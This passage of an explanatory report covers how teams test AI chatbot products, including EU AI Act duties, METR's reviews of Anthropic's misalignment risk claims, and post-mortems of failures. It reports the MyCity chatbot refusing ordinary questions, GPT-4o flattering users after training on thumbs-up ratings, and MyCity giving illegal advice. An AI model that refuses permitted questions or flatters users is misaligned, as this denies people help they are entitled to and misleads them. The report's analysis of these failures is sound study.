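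Another 11% in August expected no increase at all. The answers suggest that few companies see safety and policy evaluation, which includes checking whether an agent refuses when it should, as their most urgent gap. The low figure for this work doesn't mean that companies are cutting it or spending only 11% of their budgets on it. A company could double its spending on safety tests and still choose human review because it expected that to grow more. The fall from July could be chance, since 11% of the August sample is only about 15 people.

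### When it makes sense to launch early

Launching before the tests are complete can be reasonable because real users reveal things that testers can't predict. One person van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said their team didn't know what "good" looked like until it released the product. Another had watched people try a voice assistant that sometimes did something only roughly related to their request. The engineers considered this a bug, but one user was delighted and said the assistant had done just what they wanted. The team learned this by asking people to think aloud in a test session, so teams can make some of these discoveries before launch.

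Rare faults are harder to find that way. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 triggers a serious error. A test of 200 realistic questions has only an 18% chance of including one. If the city instead offers the chatbot to 1% of its users, the chatbot will handle about 100 conversations a day, or 1,400 in two weeks, with a 75% chance that the error occurs at least once. On average, the error would affect one or two people in those two weeks, compared with 140 if the city had launched to everyone. Reading each day's 100 conversations would take a caseworker about five hours.

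One interviewee said that testing should be "proportional to what is at stake". A team writing a tool to suggest titles for internal memos can reasonably try a few examples and release it to colleagues. The argument is weaker for a product that gives advice about benefits, but some ways of releasing it are much safer than others:

| | Reasonable early release | Release that needs more testing first |
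|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% of users | Every resident on the first day |
| Reversibility | The chatbot suggests appointment times, which residents can change | The chatbot tells residents whether to apply, and some miss months of benefits |
| Monitoring | Caseworkers read the conversations daily and can switch it off | The city waits for complaints |

Many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed released their agents to employees first, because mistakes did less damage there and someone could step in. Some also limited what the agent could do, for example by letting it write a bug report but not change a live system. The city could start by giving the chatbot to its own caseworkers. It would still need to monitor the chatbot, because wrong suggestions can mislead caseworkers, as they did in the Los Angeles experiment.

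A small release isn't enough protection when a single failure could be catastrophic, such as a reply that encourages someone to attempt suicide. The team also learns little from a small release if users can't tell that an answer is wrong, or if the consequences take months to appear. The city would need to check the advice itself, and perhaps contact some residents later to ask whether they had applied.

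The team also has to be willing to act on what it learns. If it launches with a groundedness score of 0.5 and no plan, data from real users may only confirm a problem it already knew about. Before the release, the city could name someone with the power to switch the chatbot off, and agree that this person will do so if caseworkers find that it wrongly discouraged five or more eligible households in the first 1,000 conversations.

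## Who has to test: the supplier of the model or the maker of the product?

The person with the power to switch off the city's chatbot will sometimes face a fault in another company's model. The supplier knows how it trained the model and has tested it in many ways, but not on the city's food-stamp questions. The product team knows what residents ask but can't see the training data or most of the supplier's safety results.

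In 17 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the team used a closed model, which customers can reach only through the supplier. The other three teams used open models, which anyone can download, for reasons such as lower costs or rules against sharing sensitive data.

### Faults that fall between the two

Some faults are clearly one side's responsibility. The city has to notice that its policy manual is out of date, and the supplier has to make sure the model won't explain how to build a bomb. Other faults depend on both the model and how the city uses it.

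Suppose the model ignores a retrieved passage 40% of the time when the passage contradicts what it learned in training. Only 2% of the questions in the supplier's tests involve such a conflict, so the model fails on 0.8% of all the test questions. State rules differ from federal ones in a quarter of the questions the city's chatbot receives, so it fails on 10% of them, or 1,000 conversations a day. The supplier would have little reason to investigate a failure rate of 0.8%, and a city that saw it would have little reason to worry. The 40% figure would be more useful to the city, which could multiply it by its own share of questions with a conflict.

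Both sides could also miss these faults:

| Fault | Why the supplier misses it | Why the product team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot won't tell a resident whether a drug conviction rules out food stamps | Its tests on drugs don't include questions about benefits | Nobody thought to ask about drugs |
| Replies in Vietnamese use the wrong official term for "household" | It tests Vietnamese on general topics | The caseworkers who grade replies read only English |
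| A new model writes longer replies, and the interface cuts off the end | It doesn't have the city's interface | It tested the interface with the old model |

Only the product team has the whole product, so it has to run the tests that would find these faults. But it may know less about its users than this division of labour requires. Nahar and colleagues found that privacy rules kept Microsoft engineers from reading business customers' conversations, so the engineers struggled to learn what people were doing and what worked. About a quarter of survey respondents had tried using a language model to read the conversations and report only on their quality. If a contractor ran the chatbot for the city under similar rules, caseworkers might be the only people who could check real replies.

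### What happens when the model changes

A product team changes models because a new one is better or cheaper, or because the supplier is retiring the old one. Pan and colleagues describe how prompts, evaluations and the code around a model "lock onto" that model's behaviour. For example, the city's old model might have often left out the state's rules, so the programmer added a line telling it to mention them in every reply. A new model that follows instructions more literally might explain asset limits even to someone who asked when the office opens.

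In a 2024 survey by Nahar and colleagues, 40% of the Microsoft respondents confirmed that evaluating a product after a change of model was a problem, partly because small changes could have large effects. One manager said the team had to "go through everything again". An engineer on another product listed the steps: rerun the saved tests, do red teaming, get approval from the company's Deployment Safety Board, and run an A/B test. Microsoft required the board's approval for every significant change to an LLM feature. Most product teams have no such board, but new model versions still arrive often enough to make retesting a regular job. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) covers a November 2026 discussion among seven technology leaders about the challenges they expected in 2027.

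One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran an old model beside a newer one. A team that does this has to pay for and test both models, and it can continue only until the supplier retires the old one. It could avoid forced retirement by using an open model on its own computers, but it would have to run the model itself and would miss later improvements unless it switched. Many teams write prompts for closed models instead of fine-tuning, partly because prompts work better across model upgrades.

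A retest should compare the two models question by question, because the totals can hide regressions. Suppose the city puts 200 saved questions to both models:

| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 170 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 6 |

The old model got 180 questions right and the new one 184, so the upgrade looks slightly better. But the new model got ten questions wrong that the old one got right. If the questions are typical, it would get 500 conversations a day wrong that the old one would have got right. The new model also got 14 questions right that the old one got wrong, but the overall gain could easily be chance, since two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 more than half the time.

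Some of the ten might also be random variation, so the team should run them again with both models. If seven of them are about self-employment income and the new model keeps getting them wrong, the team has probably found a real regression. It could try to fix it by changing the prompt, or postpone the switch.

The saved questions may favour one of the models. If the team collected questions that the old model got wrong and never fixed the faults, the new model will look better than it is. If the team fixed the faults by editing the prompt, the prompt now suits the old model on those questions, and the new model will look worse than it is. A fresh random sample of conversations avoids both problems. The team also has to check its LLM judge again, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two models, as they did in Fiedler's experiment.

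Grading the new model's 200 replies would take a caseworker ten hours. Three rounds of prompt changes, each with a full regrade, would bring the total to 40 hours. If the supplier gave two months' notice before retiring the old model, there would be enough time for this, provided the caseworkers could put off some of their other duties. Staying with the old model also has a drawback, because newer models have become much better at questions about asset limits.

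Suppliers often let customers request a fixed version of a model, which prevents surprise upgrades. But a supplier can still change the software that runs the model. Every night, the city could rerun a few dozen questions that a program can grade. This would cost little and might catch an unannounced change.

### How far can a team rely on a supplier's safety claims?

One Microsoft employee interviewed by Nahar and colleagues described three layers of protection against harmful replies: the model's training, the instructions in the prompt, and a filter on inputs and outputs. The researchers counted only the filter as a real guardrail and thought the other two gave a false sense of security. That may undervalue safety training, which stops many harmful replies. But a team that relies on the training is trusting the supplier's account of how well it works, and outsiders have closely checked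 few of those accounts.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is one of the exceptions. In it, Anthropic argued that as of mid-July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

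A customer can't assume this reassurance applies to the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it couldn't carry out a harmful plan, a more capable successor needs a new safety argument. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

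Customers also see less of the evidence than METR does. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

METR's other reviews also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions more than with its evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR again found the risk low but thought Anthropic's models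 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Outside evaluators are now getting more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Both are good reasons for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves customers relying on the evaluator's judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and describe which evidence they affected.

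The city can reasonably rely on this work for dangers such as help with weapons, because it has no experts of its own and its chatbot adds little to the risk. It should be more careful about suicide, because a supplier may have trained the model to offer a crisis line, but the city's instruction to discuss only food stamps could stop the chatbot from doing so. The city therefore has to test what the finished chatbot does. METR's reviews don't help with advice about benefits, since they concern catastrophic risks.

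### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that divide these duties between the supplier and the product team. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text with the July 2026 changes marked. The Act uses "provider" both for a company that supplies a general-purpose model and for an organisation that puts a finished AI system into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. The Act wouldn't normally apply to an American city that serves its own residents, but a French city that built a similar chatbot for French benefits would be both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot. The model's supplier would be the provider of the model.

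Since August 2025, Article 53 has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to document how they tested them and what they found. They must give these results to regulators on request. They must also give product teams enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The minimum list of that information includes the model's licence, input formats and training data, but not the evaluation results. A supplier could therefore provide everything on the list without telling the city how often the model ignores a retrieved passage. Article 55 also requires suppliers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but these tests also examine the model rather than the product built on it.

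The Act requires a test of the finished product only if the product is "high-risk". That category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that helps officials decide claims is therefore high-risk unless an exception applies, while one that only explains how to apply probably isn't. A chatbot that tells residents whether they seem to qualify is harder to classify.

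For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The French city would therefore have to set a pass mark before it saw the results, though the Act doesn't specify the mark. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Deployers have to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works, but they don't have to run their own tests before using it.

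Changing the model could also trigger a new formal assessment of a high-risk system if the provider didn't plan for the change in the original assessment and the change affects whether the system still meets the requirements. A team that expects to change models every year therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to write down in advance how it will retest.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include the chatbot, and August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first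 three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain both the provider's testing duties and the deployer's monitoring duties.

When negotiators reached a deal in May, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that lawmakers wanted the necessary technical standards ready before the duties took effect. European standards bodies are writing these harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Without such standards, a provider can still comply but has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing. Even with a standard, the French city would have to supply the right answers about French benefits.

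The delay left a disclosure duty in place. The law firm COBALT notes that the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. These rules require providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

### American guidance and a Canadian ruling

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It advises organisations to measure a system's performance under conditions like those in which they will use it. For the city, that means testing the whole chatbot on realistic questions. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI warns that testing before release may not match the setting in which people use a product. It notes, for example, that a system that scores well on an exam written for humans may not be reliable in the same field. The advice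 is sound, but the framework itself carries no penalty for a team that ignores it.

A product team may still be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

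In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the website more than another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

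The ruling doesn't specify what testing would have counted as reasonable care. It doesn't bind other courts, and an American city may have legal protections that an airline lacks. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company in its position could recover the money from its software supplier.

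Small payments may not change a team's incentives much. In the earlier example of a four-week delay, extra testing cost the city $50,000 and saved an expected $10,000 for the city and $90,000 for residents. If the city had to compensate the households it harmed, the testing would pay for itself only if households successfully claimed at least 44% of their losses. That seems unlikely because many households would never learn that the chatbot had been wrong.

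| Rule | Who it applies to | Status in December 2026 | Does it require a test of the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Suppliers of general-purpose models | In force | No, only of the model |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of chatbots | In force | No, but the provider should check that the notice appears |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
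| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from the same dates | No, but it requires monitoring |
| NIST framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | No, but it recommends one |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Air Canada | Decided in 2024 | No, but testing could help to show reasonable care |

The AI Act will also require companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, including models, to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will get. An American city could ask for similar terms now, such as six months' notice before the supplier retires a model and failure rates for each kind of question. A small customer may have to accept a supplier's standard contract, but before choosing a supplier it can still compare how much notice each one gives.

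## What did three public failures show about the testing behind them?

Suppliers and product teams rarely explain publicly how a fault got past their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, and journalists and auditors have worked out much of what went wrong with a chatbot that New York City ran for local businesses.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

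OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the launch:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Saved questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff used the model and judged it by impression | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | OpenAI reports no problem |
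| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage from a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI had discussed the risk, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The testers who felt uneasy didn't identify sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

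The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A change in training may have contributed. OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. With invented scores, the effect of giving user ratings more weight might look like this:

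| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The heavier weight makes training favour the flattering reply, even though neither reply has changed. OpenAI doesn't give its real weights, but its early assessment is that it believes the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

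User ratings also couldn't reveal the fault, because people tend to like sycophantic replies. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and lose money on the plan a year later. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

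Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the impressions of its own testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, would go further and let the testers block a launch unless someone persuaded them otherwise. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI hasn't said how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about most updates, a veto would stop many good ones.

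A milder rule would be to delay the launch until someone has written a test for whatever made the testers uneasy. A test for sycophancy needn't take long to write. Staff could give the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check whether it praises the plan more when it is the user's. But this would work only if someone had guessed that flattery was the problem, and the testers' comments about tone might have led to a different test.

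Such a test would also have needed a pass mark. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but also asks what those tests would have shown.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Mowshowitz objected that the company hadn't promised to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward, and argued that every goal in the Model Spec needs its own test. Those tests would have covered sycophancy, but they would miss faults that nobody had thought to write down.

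### Anthropic's two post-mortems

Anthropic did measure the quality of its model's answers in 2025, but its tests weren't sensitive enough to detect a decline that users noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run Claude:

| Bug | Effect | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | August 5 | From September 4 |
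| Corrupted output | Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | August 25 | September 2 |
| Token selection | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Late August | September 4 to 12 |

Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. The routing bug shows how a fault could get through all of these. At first it sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later.

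Suppose the model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. The table shows roughly how many questions Anthropic would have to ask before and after the fault appeared to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using the usual 95% standard:

| What the test covers | Drop in score (percentage points) | Questions needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 | 1,000,000 |
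| All requests, with 16% misrouted | 3.2 | 2,600 |
| Only the wrong servers, compared with the right ones | 20 | 80 |

Averaging over all requests dilutes the fault so much that an ordinary benchmark would almost certainly miss it, while testing each group of servers separately would find it easily. Even a million questions wouldn't help if the test requests went to different servers from users' requests. Anthropic already ran regular evaluations, but after these bugs it promised to run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

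The tests also missed the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a faulty line, sees the error message and corrects it, a test that checks only the finished code will record a success. The user still waits longer and may well notice that the agent is making more mistakes.

The faults also affected users unevenly. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people got one bad reply after another while others saw no change. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

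The token selection bug was hard to find because it came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had also been hiding this deeper bug. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause of the related problem.

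Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Reports jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's routine server change. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. It began investigating in late August, and examples from users helped it isolate the bugs.

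Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. A program can detect a Thai word in an English reply without judging the reply's quality, so this check avoids noisy scores.

Seven months later came the post-mortem on Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026. In it, Anthropic also describes how each of the three changes had got through testing:

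- **Less reasoning by default.** Internal tests showed slightly worse results on most tasks, which Anthropic accepted in return for much faster replies. Users preferred the better results, so the company had misjudged what they wanted.
- **The bug that deleted earlier reasoning.** It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic's staff also used the product themselves, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for them to reproduce.
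- **The cap on reply length.** Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the cap.

A 3% drop is easy to miss. If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two separate runs is about five percentage points. Anthropic doesn't say how large its evaluations were, so the broader set may have revealed the drop because it had more tasks, or because it included a kind of task that the cap affected more.

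Anthropic had been investigating since early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. According to Fortune (2026), some customers cancelled their subscriptions and others said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

The improvements Anthropic announced in 2025 didn't prevent the second decline. They might still have worked for the faults they were meant to catch, since the 2025 bugs were in the servers and the 2026 changes were in the product. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

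### New York City's MyCity chatbot

The closest real case to the benefits chatbot is one that New York City launched in autumn 2023 to answer questions from business owners. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, and a housing expert it contacted found errors such as these:

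| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |

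At a council hearing that September, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), the city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, described "a substantial amount of in house testing". The city had also let members of the public try the chatbot and comment on its "look and feel". Those trials could show whether people found it pleasant to use, but a shop owner who doesn't know the law can't tell whether the chatbot's advice is legal.

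A month later, another council member asked how the chatbot's accuracy had been tested before launch. Alex Foard, an official from the city's technology office, said the question would have to go back to the team, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). Foard, who didn't run the chatbot, also had no figure for how much its errors had fallen. When auditors later asked about testing, the office gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail to show whether the test had covered wrong or inconsistent answers.

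At least one of the chatbot's errors would have been easy to find. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the outlet's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Anyone who knew the law would probably have noticed the error after asking once. The city could have asked lawyers from its own agencies to write 50 questions about common legal duties and grade the replies.

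Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. Offenhartz (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *New York City's AI chatbot* that Adams argued that letting users find problems was a normal part of developing technology. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible". Real users do find faults that testers can't predict, but that is a weak defence of errors in basic housing and employment law. The city had also released the chatbot to the public without a reliable figure for how often it was wrong.

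The city made its warnings more prominent and told users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Whoever updated the page apparently hadn't checked whether the chatbot's replies agreed with the new warning.

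In the summer of 2024, the city replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and added controls to stop the chatbot from answering questions outside its subject. Fraser told the September hearing that staff had also searched for other times people had asked the questions in the press reports, and had found very few (citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024)). That was a sensible way to look for people who might have received the same bad advice, but it couldn't show how often the chatbot was wrong about anything else.

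By 2025, refusing to answer had become a problem too. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a weekly report in which city staff found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. When the auditors asked about a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot refused the first time and gave a detailed answer the second time. It also gave an informative reply to a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", which could disadvantage people with limited English.

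The city and the auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked, partly because they divided by different totals:

| Measure | City's figure | Auditors' figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate replies | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% (August 2025) | The city divided by prompts recorded, the auditors by questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% | 71% | The city divided by all responses, the auditors by the people who gave a rating |

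People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. Fifty is about 2.3% of 2,200, close to the city's figure, which counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied. The auditors' 71% is the negative share of the 70 ratings, and it may be too high because annoyed users may be more likely to click. If each rating applied to one question, the share of unsatisfactory replies could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, so the ratings can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

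The accuracy figures are more useful, but they also have problems. The city didn't count replies that its staff marked "Room for Improvement", and its August report recorded no inconsistent answers, though the auditors easily found some. In its written reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit, the technology office said it already reviewed responses every week and did red teaming. It also complained that the auditors had relied on isolated examples. That was partly fair, since the auditors said they couldn't generalise from their test results. After two years, the city still had no error rate that both the office and the auditors accepted.

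A budget shortfall led the city to shut down the chatbot. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the outlet's reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money. By February 4, the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

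### What the three organisations missed

These failures had different causes, so the same remedy wouldn't have worked for all of them:

| Case | Weakness in the testing | What would probably have helped | From release to fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Nobody measured sycophancy | A test for it and a pass mark | 4 days until the rollback began |
| Claude's routing bug | Averages were too insensitive | Separate tests of each group of servers | 30 days until the first fix |
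| MyCity chatbot | No convincing evidence of accuracy tests before launch | Legal questions graded by experts | Over two years |

More test questions of the same kind would not have helped OpenAI, and would have helped Anthropic only at enormous expense. New York City needed someone who knew the right answers. The city was also the slowest of the three to act, although its chatbot's errors were the easiest to check. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which could restore an earlier version that worked, the city had no earlier version known to give sound legal advice. But it could have switched the chatbot off at any time, and it described the page as only a trial.

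OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their own accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Both companies had reasons to present the faults as understandable and fixed. Still, they disclosed embarrassing facts that customers would have struggled to discover, such as OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts. New York's case is public mainly because reporters tried the chatbot and the Comptroller audited it.

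Published failures are a poor guide to which organisations test badly. A company that explains its mistakes can look worse than one that keeps quiet, and a test that catches a fault before launch seldom makes the news. Faults that users can see, such as flattery or Thai characters, are also more likely to become public than a wrong answer that an eligible family believes. About half of the organisations in VentureBeat's surveys recalled a failure after a successful test, and most have probably never published an account of it.

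## Do better tests or tighter limits make products more dependable?

A team worried about its product can test it more thoroughly, to find and fix more faults, or limit what the product may do, so that each fault does less damage. If the city's chatbot sometimes gets the savings rule wrong, the team could rerun questions about savings after every change. It could also stop the chatbot from telling anyone that they don't qualify. Many teams do some of both, though there is little direct evidence on how well either works.

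### Turning real faults into tests

Girme and colleagues at Airbnb and the guide on hamel.dev recommend similar procedures. For the benefits chatbot, with a small trial release added, the steps would be:

1. A caseworker reads about 100 varied conversations and notes the first thing that goes wrong in each, since an early mistake often causes later ones. The caseworker doesn't try to explain the cause, and includes problems that have nothing to do with the model, such as a missing link.
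2. The team groups similar notes and counts them.
3. Programmers fix the obvious faults, then write a check for each important group that remains.
4. The team saves the questions that exposed faults, adds some ordinary ones, and reruns them all whenever it changes the prompt, the model or the documents.
5. If the new version passes, the team releases it to a few users first.
6. Each week the team checks a sample of live conversations and adds any new kind of fault to the saved questions.

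In Airbnb's fictionalised example, 15 of the first 100 replies invented policy details, eight were correct but too long, five refused valid questions and three had broken formatting. The city's groups might look like this:

| Fault | Conversations (of 100) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a savings limit the state has dropped | 9 | An LLM judge compares the reply with the state's rule |
| Refuses an ordinary question | 5 | Saved questions that the chatbot has to answer |
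| Gives a dead link | 4 | A program opens every link |
| Overflows the text box | 3 | A program counts characters |

The team shouldn't set its priorities by the counts alone. Even if dead links were the most common fault, the savings error would matter more, because it could keep an eligible family from applying.

According to hamel.dev, a team that passes all its tests probably isn't testing hard enough, and a pass rate of 70% may be more informative. That makes sense for a set of difficult new questions. But the city should expect to pass nearly all the questions about faults it has already fixed, because a failure there means an old fault has returned. Reporting the two sets separately would be clearer.

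The guide's developers say they spent 60% to 80% of their development time on this kind of work. They suggest that teams just starting out spend at least 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. At that minimum, a reader of 50 outputs has 36 seconds for each, while a caseworker needs three minutes to check a reply about food stamps. Even a perfect reader of 50 outputs would have at most a 40% chance of seeing a fault that affects one output in 100.

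Both sources describe what experienced people do, but neither compares teams that follow the procedure with similar teams that don't. Girme and colleagues write that invented details became much rarer after the team in their example improved its search step, but they give no figure. The guide on hamel.dev includes a warning that it contains "sharp opinions" rather than universal truths.

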